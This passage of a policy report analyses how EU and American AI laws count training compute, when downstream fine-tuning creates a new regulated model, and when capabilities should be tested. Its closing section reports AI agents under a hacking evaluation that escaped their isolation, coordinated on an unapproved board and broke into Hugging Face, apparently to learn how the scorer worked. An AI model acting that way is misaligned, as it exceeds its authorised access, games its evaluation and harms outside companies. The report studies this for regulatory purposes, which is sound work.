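Their claim about size was right at the time. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's large model Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for pre-training. But the share was already growing. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter reported that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training is the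 part of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Epoch AI guessed that reasoning training for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. One or two more tenfold increases in reasoning compute would make the two equal. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning training uses most of a developer's chips, but by then, counting only pre-training would leave out half of the compute or more.

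The argument from scaling laws still has some force, since nobody has a reliable formula connecting the combined total to capability. Heim and Koessler would account for post-training indirectly, when choosing the threshold and when testing the finished model. A lower threshold would work if all developers split their compute between pre-training and post-training in similar proportions. But suppose two companies each pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and one then adds 10^24 of fine-tuning while the other adds 9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Both models have the same pre-training count, although the second took almost twice as much compute. A company near the threshold would also have a reason to shift compute from pre-training to post-training.

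The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. This is nearly the opposite of what he and Koessler recommended a year earlier, though not every author endorses every claim in the 2025 study.

The total should include later training, which may soon be the largest part of training. Counting only pre-training would give a final figure on a known date, so a company that finished pre-training below the threshold could plan its updates without checking the law again. That certainty is useful, but it does not justify leaving later training out.

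### The same compute, different gains

Epoch AI's main criticism, which applies to any simple total, is that an operation spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than one spent on further pre-training. Its first example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting). The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI argues that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed these scores very little.

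This comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o or said how much compute the extra training took. Some of the gain also comes from compute used when o1 runs, since it reasons for longer before it answers.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because the company published more about its training. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. These steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so the gain in other subjects may be smaller.

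If operations differ this much in value, a law could in theory give reinforcement learning a greater weight. Heim and Koessler cite post-training gains equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in pre-training compute. At the low end of that range, a model pre-trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would perform like one pre-trained with 3.5 × 10^26, well past the American threshold. But the multiplier depends on the technique, the task and the strength of the base model, and developers are constantly changing all three, so no legislature could set a sensible number. Counting each operation once undervalues reinforcement learning, but less than leaving it out would.

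### What the EU guidelines count

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including compute used outside training itself. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by a model. The compute used to generate this data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten.

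The American clauses name far fewer activities than the Commission's list, as the table shows. The Commission says its list may change as the technology changes.

| Activity | EU guidelines | SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | No express rule |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Left out | No express rule |
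| Training a parent model for distillation | Left out | No express rule |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | Left out | Arguably part of reinforcement learning |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model | Counted | No express rule |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks and misuse) | Left out | No express rule |
| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | Left out | No express rule |

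Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could put a model above the American threshold. Epoch AI reports that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25. Adding a quarter of the pre-training figure for synthetic data would raise the total to about 1.08 × 10^26. California has no rule on whether to include this compute. "Computing for the original training run" could be read to cover preparing the data, but it more naturally means the run itself.

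Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model has to generate many attempts before its developer can reward the good ones. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They would include the generation because it depends on the model's current state and has little value for training another model. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data leads to the same result. SB 53 and the federal bill cover computing "for" reinforcement learning, which should include generating the attempts.

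Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that a developer can reuse for other models, even if the data is private, whereas the Commission would count it when the data is private. The Commission's rule is easier to check, since a regulator can tell whether data is public more easily than it can judge how useful the data would be for other models. But if two models are trained on the same private data set, all the compute used to generate it may be counted towards each of them.

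The Commission's treatment of parent models and reward models is harder to defend. Both contribute to capability, which is supposed to be the general test. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. It kept 97% of its parent's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. Under the guidelines, only that 3% would count towards DistilBERT's total.

New York initially tried to close this gap. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explains that the law the governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, while California's law doesn't address distillation. The 2026 amendment brought New York's definitions close to California's and appears to have removed the distillation test.

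### Crossing the threshold after release

Suppose a company finishes pre-training a model on 31 March 2028, after 7 × 10^25 operations. It then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 9 × 10^25, and releases the model on 1 June. On 15 August its management approves a large update. Training for the update starts on 1 October, runs at a steady rate for 20 days and adds 2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The company releases the new version on 1 November. Suppose also that the company meets every financial test and has never trained a larger model, and that the federal bill has been law in its current form for more than a year.

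| Method of counting | 31 March | 1 June (first release) | 1 November (updated release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 | 7 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26, above threshold |
| FRONTIER bill | 7 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26, above threshold |
| EU guidelines | 7 × 10^25, above threshold | 9 × 10^25, above threshold | 1.1 × 10^26, above threshold |

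The model passed the EU threshold one-seventh of the way through pre-training, so the update doesn't change its status there. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risk.

In California, the June release was lawful without a transparency report if the company had no plan at the time to train the model past 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires the report before or at the same time as deployment of a frontier model, and no provision makes an earlier release unlawful because of later training. If the company had already scheduled the update by June, the answer is less certain, because a court might treat the unfinished model as a frontier model and find that the company released it without a report. A cautious developer would publish the report in June, since it would already have most of the information.

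The company probably becomes a frontier developer on 15 August, nearly seven weeks before the update starts, because it has already begun training this model and now intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. Since it also meets California's revenue test, it needs a published safety framework immediately. The total passes 10^26 on 11 October, which makes the model a frontier model on any reading. From then on, the company must report critical safety incidents involving the model within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

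The transparency report is due by 1 November. SB 53 requires one for "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The June version wasn't a frontier model, so the November version counts as new, and the company can't avoid the report by arguing that the changes were minor. It can make that argument for later updates. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a report, so they largely set their own test.

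Under the federal bill, the count is the same but the order of events is different. The bill has no clause about intended compute, so on the strict reading the company becomes a frontier developer on 11 October. The report on the new version is due by 1 November, but the framework wouldn't be due until 9 January 2029, 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The report must cover risk assessments conducted under the framework, and in November there may be no framework and so no assessments to describe. Congress could fix this by requiring a basic risk assessment in the first report, whether or not the framework exists.

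The same example illustrates the EU rule if every figure is divided by ten. The model is then released at 9 × 10^24 operations, and the update brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25. On the Commission's reading, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of 15 August, and the model acquires systemic-risk status on 11 October.

The provider could object that Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as including activities intended to enhance the model "prior to deployment", and this model had been on the market since June. The Commission has the better argument. Article 51 refers to the compute used for training without limiting it to the period before deployment, and the word "including" in the recital allows for other activities. The updated version had also not been deployed when it was trained.

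The undivided figures would matter in the EU if the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to any update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

To spare developers unnecessary record-keeping, Erben and colleagues would let them leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. The update in this example is about 18%, so a company could leave it out, report 9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. The exemption is meant for minor techniques, and the regulator could ask for the missing figure, but it would first have to suspect that the figure mattered. A developer within 20% of a threshold should not have the exemption.

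### Versions and branches

After November, the company may keep selling the June version to customers who don't want to switch. Whether that version is now a frontier model depends on whether the two versions count as one model.

The European Commission counts later training by the same provider towards the total, since it treats all of that provider's development as one model. This prevents a provider from escaping its duties by giving each update a new name. Oddly, it also means that in the EU version of the example, weights unchanged since June acquire systemic-risk status in October because their developer has trained a successor. The Commission's *General FAQ* also rejects the idea that every fine-tuning creates a new model, though mainly to protect other companies that adapt an existing model.

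The American wording refers to modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the result is a separate model that inherits its predecessor's compute. The June version would then stay at 9 × 10^25. California would encourage, but not require, the company to report a critical safety incident involving that version. This seems better for an old version, since its abilities haven't changed. Developers still gain nothing by renaming a model, because the compute carries over.

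Counting is harder when a developer trains several models from the same base. For example, a developer might pre-train a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, then use another 4 × 10^24 to train a chat model from it and another 8 × 10^24 to train a coding model. If each model's total includes only the base and its own later training, the chat model has 9.9 × 10^25 and the coding model has 1.03 × 10^26, so only the coding model crosses the American threshold. If the base and all later training count as one model, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 and both products cross it.

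None of the texts expressly specifies which count to use. The Commission's broad idea of a model supports the single total, but its rule that compute must contribute to "the model's capabilities" supports separate counts, because the coding training contributed nothing to the chat model. The American phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning" could cover both branches if read very literally. Counting each branch separately, together with the earlier training it builds on, makes more sense because the result then reflects the training that the product received. This method doesn't let a developer divide a large run into small ones, because each branch's count still includes all the compute used to train the base model.

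Developers can also merge branches by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. Erben and colleagues note that this is standard practice at some companies, and that merging can increase compute faster than capability. The Commission counts the training behind all the weights that go into the merged model. If the developer merged the chat and coding models, the correct total would be 1.07 × 10^26, because the base was trained only once. Adding the two models' separate totals would give 2.02 × 10^26, which counts the base twice. The guidelines would be clearer if they stated that shared training counts once. They do cover the related case where a developer starts a new pre-training run from old weights, and they count the old compute towards the new model.

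There is disagreement about how the EU rules apply to smaller copies of a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as attributing the original model's compute to distilled and quantised variants. This fits the Commission's view that later development by the same provider belongs to one model in the case of quantisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex on distillation, which lets the provider leave out the compute used to train the parent model. A provider could argue that its distilled model is a new model with a small compute total, while the Commission could answer that the provider has only developed the parent further. The guidelines support both positions, so a provider that distils a systemic-risk model should ask the AI Office before relying on the smaller figure.

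### Failed runs

If a developer abandons a full pre-training run and starts again from random weights, the first run's compute should not count towards the second model's total, because the first run contributes only experience to the second. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention abandoned frontier runs, but the principle behind excluding exploratory research and failed data experiments should apply to them too. The American texts count the training of "a" model, and the discarded run trained a different one. If the developer instead starts the next run from the failed run's weights, the compute used to produce those weights has to count.

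Partial failures are more common and less clear. During a long run, the developer may find that training has become unstable, return to a copy of the weights saved several days earlier and continue from there. The operations performed after that copy was saved updated parameters that no longer exist. Suppose a developer discards 5 × 10^24 operations in this way, and another 9.8 × 10^25 produce the final weights. The chips performed 1.03 × 10^26 operations, but only 9.8 × 10^25 contributed to the finished model. Neither the American texts nor the EU guidelines have a specific rule for this. The lower figure better fits the idea of compute that trained the model, but a regulator who has only the data centre's records will see the higher one, so the developer should keep a log of every restart.

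## When does another company's fine-tuning create a new regulated model?

Many companies build products by fine-tuning another developer's model. If the original developer did that training, the compute would count towards the model's existing total. When another company does it, the law has to specify whether the result is a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether the original compute counts towards that company's total.

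Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not specify who must then comply. To fill this gap, the European Commission's guidelines provide that a downstream modifier (a company that further trains another company's model) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

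### One-third of the original compute

The Commission expects a change of that size when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. It chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. For a dense model, the formula 6 × P × D estimates compute from the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). The modifier and the original developer train the same number of parameters, so P cancels and the comparison depends only on the amounts of data. A company fine-tuning a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to use more than about 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

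Few companies do anything like this today, as the Commission acknowledges, but it expects the number to grow.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's total training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute one-third of a legal threshold. That is one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model.

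| Original model's compute | Line if the modifier knows the total | Line if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 4.5 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 (systemic risk) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Suppose two companies each fine-tune a copy of the model in the third row with 10^25 FLOP, at a steady rate over 25 days. The first company knows the original total. It uses 22% of that total, which is below its threshold of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it never becomes a provider. The second company doesn't know the total and can't estimate it, so its threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it becomes a provider on the ninth day.

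### The modifier's duties

If the original model is not a systemic-risk model, the modifier's duties cover only its own changes. The modifier must document the modification, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier then has the full duties of a systemic-risk provider. These include notifying the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, which may happen before training begins. The European Commission's *General FAQ* omits these much heavier duties and describes the duties for significant modifications as documenting the changes and the new training data.

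The original provider keeps its duties for its own model. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both companies may have to comply. The Commission also places duties on the modifier because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications in its risk assessment, although the Commission doesn't say so directly in the guidelines.

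### Who gains from disclosure?

For a model that has crossed the compute threshold, the substitute line is never higher than one-third of the model's true total compute. A modifier therefore gains nothing by not knowing the true total and has good reason to ask for it. The original developer has less reason to share the figure, because it bears none of the extra duties and may regard its compute as a trade secret. It does have some incentive, since a company planning a large modification would rather start from a model with a published total. The developer could also disclose the number privately in the licence.

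The Act's documentation rules don't close this gap. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers give the authorities information about computational resources, while the documentation for companies that build on the model covers its tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data. Adding one compute figure to the companies' documentation would make the substitute thresholds unnecessary in most cases.

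The disclosed figure would still be an estimate. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer whose true total is 4.5 × 10^25 could report from about 3.5 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25. The modifier's threshold would then fall between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. A developer that wanted to attract modifiers would have a small incentive to choose a high estimate.

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train can have a higher threshold than one that does, if the Commission has designated a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. If that model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a modifier that knows this and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one that doesn't.

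The guidelines also don't specify the date on which the modifier's knowledge is assessed. Suppose the second company in the example finishes its run and notifies the Commission, and a month later the original developer publishes its total. The company's 10^25 FLOP turns out to be 22% of that total, so it could argue that it is no longer a provider, or never was one. The better date is probably when the modifier commits chips to the run, because a later disclosure would then neither cancel nor create duties. But the modifier should have to ask for the figure first, or the "cannot be expected to know" test would be too easy to meet.

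The substitute lines would change if the thresholds they are based on changed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the threshold rose to 10^26 and the 4.5 × 10^25 model lost its systemic-risk status, a modifier that didn't know the model's training compute would face the lower substitute line of 3.3 × 10^22, a hundredth of the present one. Many more modifiers would then have duties, though lighter ones.

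### Several modifiers in a row

Several companies can fine-tune an open model in turn. Suppose company A trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights and the compute figure. Company B fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result. Company C then fine-tunes B's version, and company D fine-tunes C's, each using as much compute as B did. Together, B, C and D use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 80% of what A used. Whether any of the three becomes a provider depends on which amounts of compute the law compares.

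| Company | Its own compute as a share of A's | Its own compute as a share of the version it received | All modifications so far as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| C | 27% | 21% | 53% |
| D | 27% | 17% | 80% |

The guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification" and to "the original model", and have no rule for a chain of modifications. Their wording fits the first column best, because B never became a provider and, on the Commission's approach, A's model still has only one provider. The second column is the most lenient, since the threshold rises with each modification. If each company added just under a third of the compute already used for the version it received, the total would more than double after three companies without any of them reaching the threshold.

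Only the rule in the third column covers the chain, but it makes C responsible for the whole change even though B did half the work. C may also not know how much compute B used. A fairer version would count earlier modifications only if their makers had published how much compute they used. This would work best if everyone who modifies a systemic-risk model had to publish that figure.

The provider is easier to identify when companies deliberately split the development work. A company that has others develop a model on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider, and the coordinator of a consortium usually is too. It is less certain how the rule applies when one company modifies a model in several rounds. The guidelines don't state that the compute from those rounds is added together, but they don't treat an original developer's stages as separate models, which suggests that it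 should be. Otherwise, a modifier could avoid the rule by taking a break between runs.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the data but the original developer's computers do the training, which makes it harder to decide who has modified the model. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the original developer may count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data. A later FAQ from the AI Office links responsibility to operational control as well as the extent of the modification, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

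### When the original model keeps growing

A may continue training its own model after B copies it. Suppose B copies the weights in January, when A's total is 4.5 × 10^25, and finishes modifying them in August, using 2 × 10^25. By September, A has trained its own version to 7.5 × 10^25. B's work is 44% of the January total but 27% of the September total.

Under the guidelines, A's later training belongs to the same model, while B's is a modification by another actor. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the April 2025 draft of the guidelines with the final text, confirms that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, not to the original provider. But the guidelines give no date for measuring "the training compute of the original model". Because they treat all of A's versions as one model, B could claim that the September figure now applies.

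The January figure is better because the ratio is meant to estimate how much B changed the model it received, and A's later training contributed nothing to B's copy. A fixed figure also prevents B from losing its duties because of something A did. For this, A would have to publish a total for each released version, since a single running total would not give B enough information.

### California's fixed line

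Under California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, a company would have created a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The company would not have needed to know the original model's total training compute to apply this test. The bill calculated the cost using compute prices at the start of fine-tuning, just as it used prices at the start of training for original models.

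The $10 million cost test would rarely have made a difference. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at a hypothetical price of $2.00 an hour. The price would have to fall below about 48 cents an hour for the test to exclude such a run.

For an original model just above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047 is almost the same as the EU's one-third, but the two diverge as models grow. For an original of 10^27, the EU threshold is 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original. A fixed threshold is easier for a modifier to apply, because it only needs to know whether the original is covered, but it would cover proportionally smaller changes to larger models. It doesn't solve the problem of several companies modifying a model in turn either, because three companies could each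 add 2.9 × 10^25 operations without creating a new covered model.

When fine-tuning used less compute than the threshold, SB 1047 left responsibility with the original developer, which had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" didn't pose unreasonable risks. But a copy fine-tuned below the threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out cheaper fine-tuning, even though the bill elsewhere listed removing a model's safeguards among the modifications it was meant to address.

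### Whose total includes the original compute?

A modification can also take a model over a threshold that the original had not reached. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original. The modifier isn't a provider under the one-third test if it knows the original figure, and the original provider's own total is still 9 × 10^24, so neither has to notify the Commission. This can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

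If the modifier instead adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 44% of the original model's training compute, it becomes a provider. Under the guidelines' annex, the original compute counts toward the modified model's total. That total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, although the modifier contributed less than a third of the compute. The Commission could close the gap in the first case by making a modifier a provider whenever its work takes the combined total past 10^25 FLOP.

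The American texts are less clear about whether a modified model inherits the original's compute. *California SB 53* (2025) counts later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25. If "the developer" can mean B, the result is a frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the clause covers only changes a developer makes to its own model, the two companies' totals stay separate and neither passes the 10^26 threshold.

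SB 53 removes much of the difficulty because its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". B has used 4 × 10^25 operations, so it isn't a frontier developer even if it has made a frontier model. Nor is a small company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. But a company that is already a frontier developer because of another model appears to need to publish a transparency report if it deploys a substantially modified version of a competitor's frontier model, however little compute it used.

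Unlike California's law, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives does not refer to the computing power that the person has used. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and a regulator could take that quantity to be the model's combined total. B would then be a frontier developer. The bill's financial tests would still exempt most modifiers from the duties of a large frontier developer, but not a wealthy company that builds on open models. Congress could remove the ambiguity by copying California's wording.

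The federal bill also gives the original developer some responsibility for what others may do. It can require a risk assessment when the developer releases the weights or enables fine-tuning, before any modifier starts work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a similar approach as one option. It also considers requiring modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities themselves, and warns against burdening them unnecessarily.

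### Measuring changed behaviour

These compute thresholds are all proxies for how much the model has changed. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an expectation and cites no measurements to support it. A company could use 10^22 FLOP to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the original model took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that would be only about 0.02% of the original compute, but it might change the systemic risk considerably. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative", so it could still find that the company had become a provider. However, its FAQ describes modifiers as providers "specifically when" they pass one-third, which would give the company a reasonable defence.

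A test of behaviour would compare the original and modified models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects its collection of such studies to inform policy, but the studies don't represent the Commission's position.

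The method they prefer gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's score in a domain, m is the modified model's score, and d is the distance between the two models. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if d exceeded a set threshold. The measure suits chains of modifiers because successive changes in the same direction add up. If company B raises two of the scores of A's model by a total of 0.5 and company C raises them by another 0.6, C's version is 1.1 away from A's. With a threshold of 1.0, neither change alone would create a new model, but the two together would. If C had instead reversed B's changes, the distance from A's model would be zero. The measure still wouldn't determine which company should have the duties.

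The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the models always make the same choice with full confidence, so a lower κ means a larger change. The two methods can give different results, because a modified model may get as many questions right as before but different ones, which lowers κ without changing the capability scores.

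Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability scores because a general-purpose model is defined by the range of tasks it can do. That makes sense for measuring changes in generality, but the scores seem less suitable for systemic risk, since training on a narrow subject such as weapons might barely affect four broad scores. Comparing results question by question on a carefully chosen benchmark would be more likely to detect the effect of such training. Neither method directly measures whether a model has become more prone to cause harm, and the researchers leave tests of such tendencies to later work.

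The tests also become possible at different times.

| Test | Earliest date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original compute | When the modifier plans its run | The original total or a substitute line |
| Other features of the training, such as the amount of data | When the modifier plans its run | Experiments linking them to changed behaviour |
| Capability scores | When a modified version exists | Tests of both models |
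| Question-by-question answers | When a modified version exists | The same questions for both models, preferably with answer probabilities |

Developers can't yet use the second row with much confidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that researchers apply one training method to several models in varying amounts, measure the change in capability each time, and set a limit only if the amount of training predicts the change well. The relationship may differ between methods. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of added parameters and costs less than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one, so the same compute can produce very different changes. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which computation is one part.

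A compute threshold is the only one of these tests that can reliably start a notice period before training, so the EU should keep it for that. It should judge modifications below the threshold by the model's behaviour, tested after training and before release. Requiring the full comparison for every small fine-tune would be excessive, but a company modifying a systemic-risk model could first run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities and weakened safeguards, and do the full comparison only if the results differed from those of the version it started from. A company that downloaded the weights can keep a copy of that version, but one that fine-tuned through an API depends on the original developer to preserve it.

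## When should a model's capabilities be tested?

A developer can estimate a model's compute from a plan, but it can test behaviour only once there is a model to run. Useful tests can begin partway through pre-training and continue for years after release. Early tests leave more time to prevent harm, while later ones measure more accurately what people will be able to do with the model. The American state laws mostly leave the timing to the developer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which don't amount to a timetable for tests.

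### What a result applies to

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and scores its attempts. The score applies to one version of the model in one set-up. Another month of training produces a different version, which may be better at the same tasks or less likely to refuse them.

Tools can affect a model's capabilities as much as training does, even though adding them doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that can only write text may be able to describe a cyberattack. The same model may be able to carry one out if it has an internet connection, a place to run code and a scaffold, which is software that lets it work through a long task step by step.

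The third part of the set-up is the compute used when the model runs. A dense model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or about two operations per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16. Neither figure counts towards the training total, but the longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't. When ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its reasoning puzzles in December 2024, the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with about 172 times as much run-time compute.

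Users can also spend the extra compute on repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 50 attempts and 98% after 200. Repetition helps most when the user can recognise a success quickly. A software exploit works or fails within seconds, whereas someone following a model's biological protocol might need months in a laboratory to find out whether it works. A test with one attempt per task is therefore more misleading for hacking than for biology.

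The same arithmetic limits what a test can prove when the model never succeeds. If a model fails all n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, the true rate could still be about 3%, and at a 3% rate someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

A law that attaches duties to "a model capable of X" therefore needs to specify the test set-up. At a minimum, the tester should record the model's version, the tools it had, the run-time compute, the number of copies running together, and whether the safeguards were on.

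### Four possible dates

| Date | What a test can show | What it misses | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Whether a partly trained version already has a dangerous ability, and how fast scores are rising | Gains from the remaining training and from better tools | The developer, by pausing the run or tightening security |
| Before internal use | What the model can do with the company's own tools and access | Later updates and outside users' methods | The developer, by limiting staff access; outsiders only if they have been told |
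| Before deployment | What a nearly final version can do, and whether its safeguards work | What large numbers of users will discover | The developer, by delaying release; regulators and evaluators with early access |
| At intervals afterwards | The effect of updates, new tools and new techniques | Harm since the last test | The developer or a regulator, by restricting a hosted model; nobody can recall published weights |

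Tests during training tend to understate ability, because a model that has only been pre-trained follows instructions poorly. A developer can get a better estimate by copying the half-trained model and briefly fine-tuning the copy for the test. This takes little compute. With the 100-billion-parameter model above, 1,000 tasks with 100 attempts each and 100,000 tokens per attempt would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.02% of the 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP needed to pre-train such a model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Repeating the test ten times during the run would use about 0.2%.

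The case for testing before internal use is that staff may give the model more access than any customer would get, including to the company's source code and chips. They may also use it to build its successor. The date internal use begins is harder to fix than the other dates, because engineers start trying a model as soon as it can follow instructions. California's SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has no such qualifier, and would require the framework to explain how the developer reviews test results before deciding on any internal use. As in California, the developer would report the risks from internal use only every three months, so a model could be in use for most of a quarter before the government heard about it.

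Testing just before deployment gives outsiders their first chance to test something close to the finished product, but it is also the most awkward time commercially, because the release date is set and customers are waiting. The House bill makes outside testing easier by excluding from "deploy" any third-party access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An outside evaluator could therefore have the model for weeks before the developer had to publish a report. But early access for selected customers would count as deployment.

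Of the four options, only testing at intervals can detect improvements made by people other than the developer. For example, a stranger could write a scaffold a year after release that makes the model more capable. If the weights are public, though, a new test can only warn people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

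METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

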